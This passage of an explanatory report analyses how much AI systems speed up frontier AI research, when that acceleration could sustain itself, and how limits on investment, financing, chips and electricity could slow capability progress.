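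Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no series for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. The exact fraction doesn't matter, but keeping it constant means that the number of near-frontier experiments, one of the two inputs in the second version, never changes either. The second version also uses the training-compute figures on both sides of its equation, so its very close fit to the data is partly automatic. Pay figures for many years are guesses from job advertisements and salary websites, and the headcounts don't separate researchers from other staff.

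Still, two pieces of evidence favor the second version's account of how research works. If the first version were right, adding training compute to the equation shouldn't have changed σ, but σ fell from 2.58 to about zero. OpenAI's computing power per employee also nearly tripled between the end of 2023 and early 2026. If raw compute and researchers were strong complements, its researchers should by now have more compute than they can use, but frontier companies keep spending most of their research money on compute, which the need for ever larger experiments would explain.

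Ho and Whitfill use σ = 1 as a middle case. The return to adding researchers alone is then the overall return (0.96) multiplied by labour's share of the cost (about a third), or about 0.32. If a company tripled its research staff every year without adding compute, efficiency would eventually improve about 1.4-fold a year, compared with about twofold if it tripled compute every year without hiring. With a σ well below 1, neither approach could sustain progress for long.

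Experiments could narrow the range. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much they improve their methods. Cunningham and colleagues propose varying the number of researchers as well, but acknowledge this would be expensive. As a cheaper option, they suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If near-frontier experiments and researchers can't replace each other, managers should answer that doubling only one of them would add almost nothing.

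## How much do AI systems now add to the research effort?

AI tools have probably at least doubled what a researcher at a leading company gets done, but their effect on the overall pace of AI progress is smaller. They could still change how research effort grows, which until recently happened only when companies hired more people or bought more chips. If models can do research, each better model also adds to the effort and so helps produce the next one.

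In the Jones model, a one-off rise in research effort speeds up progress only for a while. An AI model that helps with research causes such a rise, which leads to a better model and another rise. Progress settles down if each rise is smaller than the last, but if each is bigger, it keeps accelerating even with the same staff and chips, which Cunningham and colleagues call self-sustaining acceleration. They show that machines able to design better machines would not necessarily cause an intelligence explosion, as the mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that they "unquestionably" would, because ideas may get harder to find faster than the machines improve.

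### How much of the work do models do?

Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026, but research also includes choosing what to test and interpreting the results. Using a broader measure, Anthropic estimated in a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February.

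*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes how Anthropic built this measure. Its researchers sorted the work into 378 categories, weighted each by the staff time it took, and had Claude models rate how far Claude had automated it. Anthropic hasn't published the list of tasks, so outsiders can't check the result. If Claude needed no supervision on that 26%, staff could do about 1.35 times as much work in the same hours (1 / 0.74). Help with the other 74% would add to this.

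In July 2026, OpenAI announced that the share of its research compute used for coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. A share can't exceed 100%, so it must have started at 1% or less. OpenAI didn't give the current share, so it could now be 2% or 50%, for example.

According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the median member of its research organisation used more than $600 of coding-agent inference a day by mid-August, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. For comparison, the salary OpenAI advertised for a safety researcher is roughly $1,200 to $1,800 per working day. The inference figures are based on the prices OpenAI charges customers, which may be well above its own computing costs.

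Epoch AI found in October that this spending had recently been doubling about once a month. Growth has been uneven. Willison (2026), a software developer, notes that median spending stayed around $150 a day from June into July and then rose sharply. He guesses that staff had just gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. Monthly doubling can't last, because it would mean 4,096-fold growth in a year, far faster than the world's capacity to run AI agents is growing.

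By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays per workday of human labour. This doesn't mean they did three times as much research as the staff. People still had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and high-level planning made up a tiny part of what the agents wrote. The agents seem most useful for practical problems. Researchers now post fewer questions in one of the main internal channels for technical help, and one team has stopped holding help sessions.

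OpenAI describes its system as an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI ran a record number of experiments per researcher in August, but its available compute had also grown a lot, so the record can't be attributed to agents alone.

### How much faster do people work?

In the best-designed study, a 2025 trial by METR, AI made experienced open-source developers about 20% slower, though they believed it had made them about 20% faster. The developers worked on real tasks, and METR randomly chose the ones on which they could use AI. The tools dated from early 2025, and part of the slowdown came from inexperience with them, so the result is weak evidence about today's agents, but it is still a good reason to doubt people's own estimates of how much AI speeds them up.

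METR tried to repeat the trial with newer tools, but many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, even for $50 an hour on tasks they chose themselves. METR (2026) also found that 30–50% of the developers held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. The follow-up therefore missed many of the people and tasks that AI helps most, which would make its estimate of the benefit too low.

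Most of the newer evidence comes from surveys. Technical workers told METR in early 2026 that AI had made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, according to Cunningham and colleagues. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's tests and risks, Anthropic's staff reported about a fourfold gain. Developers in METR's trial overestimated their speed by a factor of almost 1.5. If Anthropic's staff did the same, the true gain would be about 2.8-fold, though nobody knows whether the two groups' errors are similar.

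Epoch AI looked for signs of faster work in the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Three AI models estimated how long each change would have taken an experienced engineer without AI, and Epoch AI added up these estimates for each of 41 core contributors on each day they worked. In the second quarter of 2026, the total exceeded 24 hours on 8% of these days, compared with 2% a year earlier. The 2% is only two days out of 101, but the share was still about 1% in late 2025, so most of the increase came in 2026.

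These estimates are an upper limit on the time saved, because engineers without AI would have written less code or found simpler solutions. The three models' estimates also varied considerably, with the highest 2.5 times the lowest for the typical change. The study is better evidence that the benefit is growing than of how big it is.

### Why eight times the code doesn't mean eight times the progress

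Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, worked out what this implies about each researcher's total output. If coding took a share β of a researcher's time before AI, and code output rises by a factor M while other work stays the same, a simple model gives

researcher uplift = M^β

With β at one half, eight times the code makes a researcher √8 = 2.83 times as productive.

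The result hardly depends on how well coding can substitute for other work. If it is a poor substitute, researchers spend less time coding and more on the tasks that hold them up. An eightfold rise in code then means that AI has greatly sped up coding, which frees a lot of time for other tasks. If coding is a good substitute, researchers spend more time on it, so a smaller speed-up can explain the same amount of code. In the table, σ is again the elasticity of substitution.

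| σ | Speed-up in coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 times |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 times |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 times |

The bigger problem is that a line of code may be less useful than it used to be. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote about 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI, although that estimate comes from only ten people. If Anthropic's code has become longer by the same factor, useful output rose 4.4-fold rather than eightfold. Kwa also allows for AI helping less with important code than with routine code, and gets an uplift of 1.8 to 2.1.

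Researchers also use AI to write code they would never have bothered to write by hand. At METR, one example was a tool that diagrams how a project's tasks depend on each other. Kwa's central estimate is an uplift of about 2.5, though others at METR disagree with the modelling. The estimate could also be too low, because it assumes AI helps only with code.

A more productive researcher still needs compute for experiments. Kwa cites a suggestion that research speed grows with labour to the power 0.55 and compute to the power 0.45. If compute stayed the same, a labour uplift of 2.83 would then make research 1.77 times as fast, and doubling its speed would take an uplift of about 3.5. This may explain why Anthropic could report a fourfold gain among its staff but write in the same system card that AI was "well short of" doubling its overall pace of progress.

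Speeding up one step also leaves the others to hold things up. At Anthropic, people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The general rule is Amdahl's law:

overall speed-up = 1 / (1 − p + p/s)

where p is the share of the work that gets faster and s is how much faster it gets. If half the work becomes ten times as fast, the whole job becomes only 1.8 times as fast. Even if that half took no time at all, the job would be only twice as fast.

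Models may be starting to help with the harder half of the work, which is deciding what to work on. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Favaro and Clark call this research and separate it from engineering, such as writing code and overseeing training. They also compared Claude's research decisions with those of human researchers. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time, up from 50% for models released in 2025. But according to that system card, most of the acceleration was still in engineering.

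### When would acceleration sustain itself?

Cunningham and colleagues multiply three numbers that together describe one trip around the loop from better models to more research and back to better models. Acceleration sustains itself if

return to research × rise in effort per ECI point × ECI points per unit of ln(efficiency) > 1

They assume a return to research of 1, so 1% more effort eventually makes algorithms 1% more efficient. They estimate the third number at 6.5 from data on how scores rise with training compute, so a tenfold gain in efficiency adds about 15 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) (6.5 × ln 10). The middle number must therefore exceed 1 / 6.5 = 0.154, which means each extra ECI point has to raise research effort by more than about 15%.

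To estimate the actual increase, they compared two Anthropic models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI had no clear benefit for engineers. If Anthropic's researchers have since become four times as productive, the average gain per point is

ln 4 / 16 = 0.087, or about 9%

To reach the threshold, research effort would have had to grow almost 12-fold over those 16 points instead of fourfold.

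Even 9% per point is a high estimate, because the fourfold gain is the staff's own estimate and refers to people's productivity rather than total research effort, which includes compute. Applying the 0.55 exponent that Kwa cites reduces the 9% to about 5%.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest another way to estimate the middle number. Older data imply that a one-point rise in the ECI is worth about as much as 15–30% more inference compute. If AI labour accounts for a tenth of research spending, that point raises total research effort by 1.5–3%. For one point to raise it by 15%, AI labour would have to account for at least half of research spending. No company publishes AI labour's share of its research spending.

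A loop too weak to sustain itself still amplifies other investment. At 9% per point, the three numbers multiply to 0.56. An extra 1% of effort from new staff or chips would raise efficiency by 1%, and the better models that result would add another 0.56%, then 0.32%, and so on, for a total of 2.3%. The investment would therefore achieve more than twice as much as it would without the loop. At 5% per point, it would achieve about 1.5 times as much.

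### What would overturn the calculation

The threshold depends on the return to research, and therefore on how fast algorithmic efficiency is improving. The table keeps Cunningham and colleagues' assumption that research effort triples each year.

| Gain in efficiency per year | Return to research | Rise in effort needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 0.37 | 42% |
| 3 times | 1.0 | 15% |
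| 6 times | 1.6 | 9% |
| 10 times | 2.1 | 7% |

All of these rates are within the range of published estimates. If Ho's guess of tenfold a year is right, the generous figure of 9% is already above the threshold, but the 5% figure, which allows for compute, is still below it.

The 9% is also an average, and the effect has almost certainly been growing. If the whole fourfold gain came in the last eight of the 16 points, the recent rate would be about 17% per point, just over the threshold. Nobody has measured the gain from one model to the next. Cunningham and colleagues would like companies to run a randomised trial comparing people's productivity with models of different ability.

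Acceleration could also start and then stop. Suppose a training run has two parts that cost the same, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that part ten times as efficient cuts the total cost by 45%, but no improvement to it can cut the total by more than half. Some improvements also have a fixed limit. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double in speed. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" for these reasons, particularly where a computer can easily check the results.

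### More AI workers or better ones?

The calculation above treats research effort as one quantity, which implies that enough weak AI systems could replace a brilliant researcher. Tadepalli points out that, by this logic, enough first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

Tadepalli's model divides research into tasks instead. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much work a unit of inference compute does on those tasks. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people hold everything up. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more tasks, so there is no additional labour. A self-sustaining acceleration needs both to improve quickly, and each has its own return, which must be above 1:

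efficiency return = 0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07

capability return = (1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93) / (0.39 × 0.86) ≈ 3.5

In the first line, 0.92 and 0.86 are the continuous growth rates of efficiency and research staff. In the second, 1.93 is the growth rate of METR's time horizon, and 0.46 is the share of that growth that comes from better methods. The factor 1.31 converts longer horizons into automated work: each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of what people still have to do. The 0.39 reflects how poorly one research task substitutes for another.

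Both returns are above 1, though the return for efficiency is only barely above it. When Tadepalli repeated the calculation 200,000 times with inputs drawn from plausible ranges, both conditions held in 49% of cases. The share was 0% among the fifth of cases with the slowest growth in efficiency and 85% among the fifth with the fastest. Tadepalli stresses that the 49% isn't the probability of an explosion, because the ranges only reflect the spread of weak evidence.

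The efficiency return may be too high because Tadepalli counts only staff as the historical research input and leaves out the rapidly growing compute that companies used for experiments. If total research effort tripled each year, a growth rate of 1.10, the return would be 0.92 / 1.10 = 0.84, and the condition would fail. On the other hand, the model gives little weight to AI with better judgement than any human researcher, which some forecasters expect to matter greatly.

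### Limits on working in parallel

Even if AI could do every research task, millions of virtual researchers might not speed up progress as much as their number suggests. In a July 2026 report for Epoch AI, the economist Phil Trammell argues that difficulties in dividing up their work, coordinating it and combining the results could hold them back. Existing models of an intelligence explosion leave out this constraint.

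The exponent λ in the Jones model captures some of the problem. At λ = 0.4, for example, a million times as many researchers would make progress about 250 times as fast, and a billion times as many about 4,000 times as fast. In practice, the need to do some steps in order limits how fast research can go. If each experiment takes a week and depends on the result of the one before, a company can run only 52 a year, however many researchers it has.

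So it matters whether AI makes each researcher faster or just adds more workers. OpenAI's figure of 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday mostly measures extra workers working in parallel, while Kwa's 2.5-fold uplift measures the speed of each researcher. AI systems might help find better ways of organising parallel work, which could raise Trammell's limit, but they would face the same limit during that search.

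### The forecast for 2027

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*). The group defines this as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI.

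Their main evidence is a recent METR estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, with about 80% of the acceleration due to AI. On a logarithmic scale, AI's share is a 1.7-fold speed-up (2^0.8). This is close to the 1.77 that follows from Kwa's simple model, but Kwa also works at METR, so the two estimates may not be independent. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true overall speed-up were anywhere from 1.3 to 3, which would put AI's share between 1.2 and 2.4.

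The group's forecasts have changed a lot this year. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding, an earlier milestone, from late 2029 to mid-2028. As recently as August, Kokotajlo, the member who expected the fastest progress, put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher arriving before 2029 at only 50%.

The group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, has a mixed record so far. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measured progress had reached about 65% of the pace they had predicted. They later revised that figure to about 75%. However, METR estimates that AI's speedup of research is about five months ahead of the scenario. Both can be true because the first comparison covers many measures and uses mostly older data.

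A 1.7-fold speed-up wouldn't sustain itself. If the pace of progress is proportional to effort, it comes to about 3.5% for each of the 16 ECI points in Cunningham and colleagues' example. The forecast therefore depends on the effect growing quickly. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) describes a way to project this growth for coding. The method is to estimate how long the uplift minus 1 takes to double, then extend the trend until AI could replace human programmers. For example, if uplift is now 2 and the uplift minus 1 doubles every six months, uplift will reach 3 in six months, 5 in a year and 9 in eighteen months.

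The projection is reasonable as long as AI does fewer and fewer tasks badly. If code review, experiments or research judgement become the bottleneck, uplift will level off even if models keep getting better at coding. Past data can't settle this, because the effect was too small to measure reliably until about a year ago.

Other forecasters also give early automation a substantial chance. In his blog post *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. In May, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. Forecasters in an August 2025 METR study gave much lower odds on a related question, whether the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029. The median expert put the chance at 20% and the median superforecaster at 8%, but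 they answered before coding agents did much of the work at frontier companies.

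## How long can investment keep growing, and what happens to progress if it slows?

Spending on frontier AI can't keep growing three- or fourfold a year far beyond 2030 unless AI transforms the world economy. Companies can probably finance the next year or so of growth, although investors have become nervous and OpenAI's revenue has stalled. If growth in computing power slows, some capability milestones would arrive four to seven years later, according to one forecast. Most of the effect would appear a year or more after spending stopped growing.

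### Why current growth rates must end

By September 2025, OpenAI had raised about $62 billion, Anthropic $30 billion and xAI $22 billion. OpenAI's total was growing 2.2-fold a year, Anthropic's 3.5-fold and xAI's 3.3-fold. At those rates, the three companies would have raised more than $20 trillion by mid-2030 and more than $800 trillion by mid-2033, which exceeds the world's total wealth of about $500 trillion.

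Revenue leads to a similar conclusion. You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI's most important number*, put the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $105 billion a year in August 2026. If that revenue tripled every year, it would match today's world economy in about six years. They don't consider this a reasonable forecast, but use it to argue that either the growth slows within six years or AI dramatically reshapes the economy.

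These extrapolations are little help in predicting when the slowdown will start. If spending triples every year, it goes from 5% of any ceiling to all of it in under three years, so the limit can look distant until shortly before companies reach it.

### Taking a larger share of the world's chips

OpenAI and Anthropic can grow faster than the chip industry for a while by taking computing power that now goes to other users. In an example from Epoch AI, the two companies start with 20% of the world's AI compute. If their compute keeps quadrupling each year and the world total keeps tripling, their share reaches about 80% after five years. If the world total instead grows at its latest rate of 2.6-fold a year, they reach that share in a little over three years.

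After that, their compute could grow only as fast as the world's. Epoch AI estimates that fourfold annual growth would then require capital expenditure to more than double every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. That estimate may be too low, because if chips become 30% more cost-effective each year, spending has to grow about 3.1-fold a year (4 / 1.3). The table compares these paths, in trillions of dollars, with the hyperscalers' recent growth of 70% a year.

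| Growth in spending | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 times a year | 1 | 1.7 | 2.9 | 4.9 |
| 2 times a year | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 3.1 times a year | 1 | 3.1 | 9.5 | 29 |

World output is a little over $100 trillion a year, so the last path would take more than a quarter of it by 2030. Epoch AI thinks such growth is feasible only if AI starts to speed up economic growth dramatically.

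If investment stopped growing, AI computing power would still increase, though more slowly, because companies would keep buying chips. The world's stock of AI computing power grew 2.6-fold last year. If spending stayed at today's level, chips kept getting 30% more cost-effective each year and nobody retired old ones, the stock would grow 1.8-fold in the first year, 1.6-fold in the second and 1.5-fold in the third.

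### Can revenue pay for it?

Anthropic's revenue reached $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026. According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Updates IPO Filing As Investors Push For Lower Valuation*, it grew 47% from the previous quarter, after growing 132% in the first quarter and 144% in the second. That is a sharp slowdown, but 47% a quarter still compounds to 4.7-fold growth a year.

OpenAI's position looks weaker. It ended November with revenue of about $50 billion a year, roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below its internal target for the quarter, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). Two flat months don't establish a trend, and some customers may have moved to Anthropic, so the two companies' combined revenue is a better guide to demand for frontier AI. Anthropic's figures are somewhat inflated by comparison,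 though, because it counts the full price of sales through cloud companies, while OpenAI counts only its share.

Anthropic has also promised to spend far more than it earns. The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO* reports commitments of $895.4 billion, mostly for computing. About $69.8 billion falls due in the year to September 2027, about 3.2 times what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the previous twelve months, so its contracts already provide for another year of rapid growth. A total of $447.5 billion falls due by the end of 2030, which averages about $116 billion a year after September 2027 and would mean much slower growth.

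However, Anthropic will probably sign more contracts. Its purchase commitments, one part of the total, rose from $55 billion at the end of 2025 to about $314 billion nine months later, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026). The $895.4 billion also excludes $125–150 billion that Anthropic plans to spend on Google's chips, because that deal has no fixed dollar commitment.

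If its revenue stopped growing, Anthropic could still meet most or all of its commitments for several years, but it couldn't keep multiplying its computing power. It held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. In November it sold shares to the public for the first time. Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge* (2026) puts the total raised at $81.3 billion, plus $26 billion in a private sale. Existing shareholders sold a small part of the public offering, so Anthropic itself received about $105 billion. Flat revenue would bring in another $290 billion or so by the end of 2030. Together, these sums would cover the $447.5 billion and leave about $80 billion for more than four years of salaries and other costs.

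### Who lends the money

Frontier companies don't have to pay for data centres up front if someone will lend against their future payments. Anthropic, for example, announced a $50 billion infrastructure plan in November 2025, when its revenue was under $9 billion a year. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt connected with the plan.

The largest deal finances more than a gigawatt of Google's AI chips. Investors committed $34.5 billion in debt to a company created to buy the chips and lease them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's lease payments repay the debt. Broadcom, which profits when more of these chips go into use, has promised to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying. Most of that $30 billion pays 5.75% interest. The other $4.5 billion has no such protection and pays 8.5%, partly because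 its lenders are last in line for repayment.

Five data centres account for the remaining $15.2 billion. Developers borrow to build them and repay the loans from rent, and Google has agreed to cover some of the losses if the rent stops.

Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier computing. Anthropic's case supports this, because lenders took on much of the risk before its revenue surged in 2026. Repeating the deal on a much larger scale may be harder. Broadcom and its financial partners want to support more than 20 gigawatts of deployments by the end of 2028, which would take up to about $700 billion at the first deal's cost per gigawatt. Broadcom's guarantee is useful only if Broadcom can afford to pay it, and a slump in demand for AI would hurt Broadcom and Anthropic at the same time.

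The hyperscalers are also running out of spare cash. Fitzgerald calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together had $62 billion of free cash flow (the cash a business generates after paying its capital expenditure) over the latest twelve months, down from $209 billion a year earlier. In the third quarter, only Microsoft's was positive. Bank of America expects hyperscalers to spend up to $1.163 trillion in 2027 and to run about $163 billion short, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026).

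They are borrowing to make up the difference. The Bank of England estimates that their AI-related bond sales will more than double in 2026 to over $305 billion, or about 8% of all bonds sold by financially sound companies (Dow Jones, *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat*, 2026). If those sales kept doubling each year, by 2029 they would equal nearly two-thirds of today's total market for such bonds. Borrowing can keep capital expenditure growing for a few years, but not indefinitely.

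### Could investors lose confidence?

Investors have sold AI shares repeatedly since late October. The four hyperscalers lost nearly $900 billion of market value after reporting third-quarter results, according to Finance.ua's *Техногіганти втратили $900 млрд капіталізації через ШІ*, which cites the Financial Times. AP's *A brutal sell-off for AI stocks sends Wall Street reeling* (2026) describes a further plunge on 5 November in the shares of companies tied to AI data centres. AI shares fell again on 4 December, partly because of the news that OpenAI had missed its target, and Nvidia lost 7.8% that day.

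Falling share prices don't reduce spending directly, and the hyperscalers said when they reported their results that they would spend considerably more in 2027 than in 2026. But when its share price falls, a company has to sell more of itself to raise the same amount, and lenders become more careful. The Bank of England found that some private credit funds, which lend outside the banking system, have become choosier about data-centre deals, according to Bloomberg's *AI firms' $4 trillion exposure amplifies global market risks* (2026). Borrowing is also expensive in general, with the US government paying about 5% on ten-year debt.

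In its *Financial Stability Report* (2026), the Bank of England calls AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". "Circular" refers to arrangements in which suppliers help fund their own customers. For example, Google, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom and Amazon, which all supply AI chips, bought Anthropic shares in the private sale. The hyperscalers' debts and off-balance-sheet commitments now exceed $4 trillion. The Bank warns that these arrangements could come under strain if expectations of AI revenue fell.

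So far, the damage is modest. Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* reports that major share indices had fallen only about 4–6% over three months, with little effect on other markets. Anthropic's listing is even stronger evidence that money remains available. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company sold its shares for $83 each, above the $70–78 range it first proposed, and that they closed 17% higher on a day when US indices hit seven-month lows. Investors seem to be choosing between AI companies rather than abandoning them all. A company that can't attract such investment may have to slow down well before Anthropic does.

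### Chips, power and local opposition

In 2026, companies have had more trouble finding computing power than finding money. Anthropic bought $5 billion of expensive short-term capacity in the third quarter because customer demand exceeded what it had booked. Rising rental prices for AI chips also suggest that supply was the tighter limit.

Local opposition could make data centres harder to build. More than 300 American cities, towns and counties have banned them or temporarily halted their construction. In July, New York became the first state to pause permits for large ones, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Inside the Box* (2026). The news site Heatmap counts at least $260 billion of projects that developers cancelled in 2026 after sustained local opposition, half of it between July and September. Random Lengths News' *Data Center Cancellations Surpass $260 Billion in 2026* (2026)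 reports that projects worth about another $1 trillion face opposition, and that developers cancelled about half the projects that met a backlash in 2026.

The research firm SemiAnalysis checked projects one by one and reached a much more reassuring conclusion. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* (2026) reports that the firm expects 38 gigawatts of new US capacity in 2027, more than double the 2026 figure, and found that moratoriums were likely to delay only 2.3 gigawatts. Most moratoriums don't cancel permits that developers already hold, and 22 of the 38 gigawatts are already under construction.

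The two findings are compatible because they concern different stages of a project. Opponents mostly stop early proposals, while the data centres due in 2027 have already passed that stage. At Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt, $260 billion would build about 7 gigawatts, most of which developers would have opened after 2027. Some developers will build elsewhere instead. SemiAnalysis also left out a pause on permits in Texas, which lawyers expect to last until mid-December. A long pause there would matter more than most of the local bans.

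Electricity will probably become a more serious constraint. BloombergNEF, an energy research firm, projects that data centres' share of American electricity will rise from just under 6% to roughly 20% by 2035. The share would grow by 13–14% a year, which is rapid for a power grid but far slower than the growth in AI computing. For AI computing to keep growing at its current pace, chips would have to become much more energy-efficient, or companies would have to build more data centres abroad.

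### How a slowdown in compute would affect capabilities

Whitfill and colleagues estimated how much slower growth in compute would delay progress on METR's time horizon. They combine their finding that the time horizon grows 0.454 times as fast as effective compute with the Jones model, using experimental compute as the only research input. They also assume that training and experimental compute grow at the same rate. With a return to research of 0.95, this gives

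growth in time horizon = 0.454 × (1 + 0.95) × growth in compute = 0.89 × growth in compute

The 1 stands for larger training runs and the 0.95 for better methods. Whatever the exact number, halving the growth rate of compute eventually halves the growth rate of the time horizon, because it slows both the growth of training runs and the search for better methods.

Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on the ratio between the two growth rates in OpenAI's record for 2018–2025 and on OpenAI's own spending forecast, which the news site The Information reported in September 2025. The spending forecast implies that compute will grow at about its historical rate until around 2028 and more slowly afterwards.

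On the old trend, models would reach a 50% time horizon of one working month in 2029, but with the slowdown they would reach it in 2033. The same milestone at 80% reliability would be delayed by seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the remaining progress happens after the slowdown. For example, if growth falls to a third of its old rate, a milestone that was one year away is delayed by two years, and one that was three years away is delayed by six.

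The delays could be even longer. When Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes, the benefit of extra compute seemed to level off slightly for the largest ones. Accounting for this increased the estimated delay in reaching a one-week time horizon from two years to seven, though they don't consider the evidence of leveling off decisive.

Events in 2026 give little sign that the slowdown has come early. OpenAI planned to triple its compute budget, and outside forecasts implied that its computing power would grow about fourfold again. OpenAI also expected its data centres to reach a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts, its computing power would grow about 3.3-fold a year over 2026 and 2027, after allowing for better chips, which is slightly below the recent trend. However, OpenAI made these plans before its revenue stalled.

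Capabilities have moved faster than the forecast assumed. Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of 12 hours in February 2026, so models need fewer than four more doublings to reach a working month, or about 167 hours. At METR's recent pace of one doubling every 129 days, they would reach it around mid-2027, before the assumed slowdown begins. The slowdown would then delay harder milestones, such as tasks that take a year.

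The faster pace also casts doubt on the model. The time horizon has grown faster since 2023, but OpenAI's computing power grew at a steady rate in 2024 and 2025. If the two always moved in proportion, compute growth should have sped up too. New methods such as reasoning may have raised the benefit from each unit of compute, and another such advance could soften a future slowdown.

### What could offset slower growth

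The most common reply is that better AI brings in the revenue to pay for its own expansion. According to You and Bye's figures, the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic more than quadrupled in 2025, then grew another 3.5-fold in the first eight months of 2026. Much of that growth came after coding agents became good enough to be widely useful. If future models become as useful for other kinds of office work, revenue could rise again.

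Weaker progress would bring in less revenue to spend on compute. Part of the recent revenue growth also comes from more customers adopting abilities that models already have, which will eventually run out. You and Bye saw possible signs of slowing by August. Combined revenue had nearly doubled in the first quarter but then took about four months to double again.

A second reply is that companies will get more from the computing power they have. Meta expects to run its Muse models at less than a tenth of the current cost within a year. If a company serves the same customers with fewer chips, it can use the rest for research. For Anthropic, this would be a one-off gain. Research, training and internal use already made up about two-thirds of its compute costs in early 2026, so even if serving customers needed no computing power, the amount available for these uses could rise by only about half.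 Better training methods could provide longer-lasting gains, but the search for them also slows once research effort stops growing.

Kwa and colleagues expect limits on compute to slow the growth of time horizons somewhat, though more investment in algorithms would partly offset this. They also expect AI systems to automate a substantial part of AI research once time horizons reach tens of hours, which would speed up progress.

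Whitfill and colleagues' forecast leaves out AI researchers because it assumes that only experimental compute limits research. In an appendix, they add human staff, growing 1.6-fold a year. Halving the growth rate of compute then slows the time horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%, so hiring at that rate offsets little of the slowdown.

AI labour could grow much faster than human staff, but it would have to grow enormously to offset a slowdown in compute. If compute growth fell from fourfold to twofold a year, the return to research were 0.95, and labour accounted for a third of research effort, the annual growth factor for research labour would have to be more than 35 times what it otherwise would be to keep the time horizon on its old path. OpenAI's use of coding agents has grown that fast for short periods, but from a very low starting point. AI systems that do research also need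 the same scarce chips as the experiments. They could offset a slowdown more easily if they found ways to learn as much from small experiments as from large ones.

### How long a funding shock takes to reach the models

Spending decisions take a long time to affect models. Anthropic usually books computing capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. Developers have to build and equip the data centres, and once chips are sold, they can take another three to six months to start running. Researchers then need time to run experiments and to train and test a model before they release it.

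Suppose Anthropic decided in January 2027 to stop signing new contracts. It would keep receiving the capacity it had already booked, so its computing power wouldn't fall below the old trend until sometime between January and July 2028. The first models affected might come out towards the end of that year. Capabilities could therefore improve quickly throughout 2027 even if funding had already stopped. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, which leaves out this delay, a change in compute affects capabilities immediately.

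Some effects would arrive sooner, because a company short of money could stop hiring, let its short-term computing contracts expire, or move chips from research to paying customers. Anthropic warned investors that its partners might fail to raise the money for the chips they had promised, so a financial crisis could reduce its computing power within months even if Anthropic itself had plenty of cash.

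A crisis could also help the companies that survive it. If weaker firms cancelled their orders, chips and half-built data centres would become cheaper, and a company with money could buy more computing power than it had planned. Total investment in AI could then fall for a year or two while research at the strongest frontier companies kept growing.
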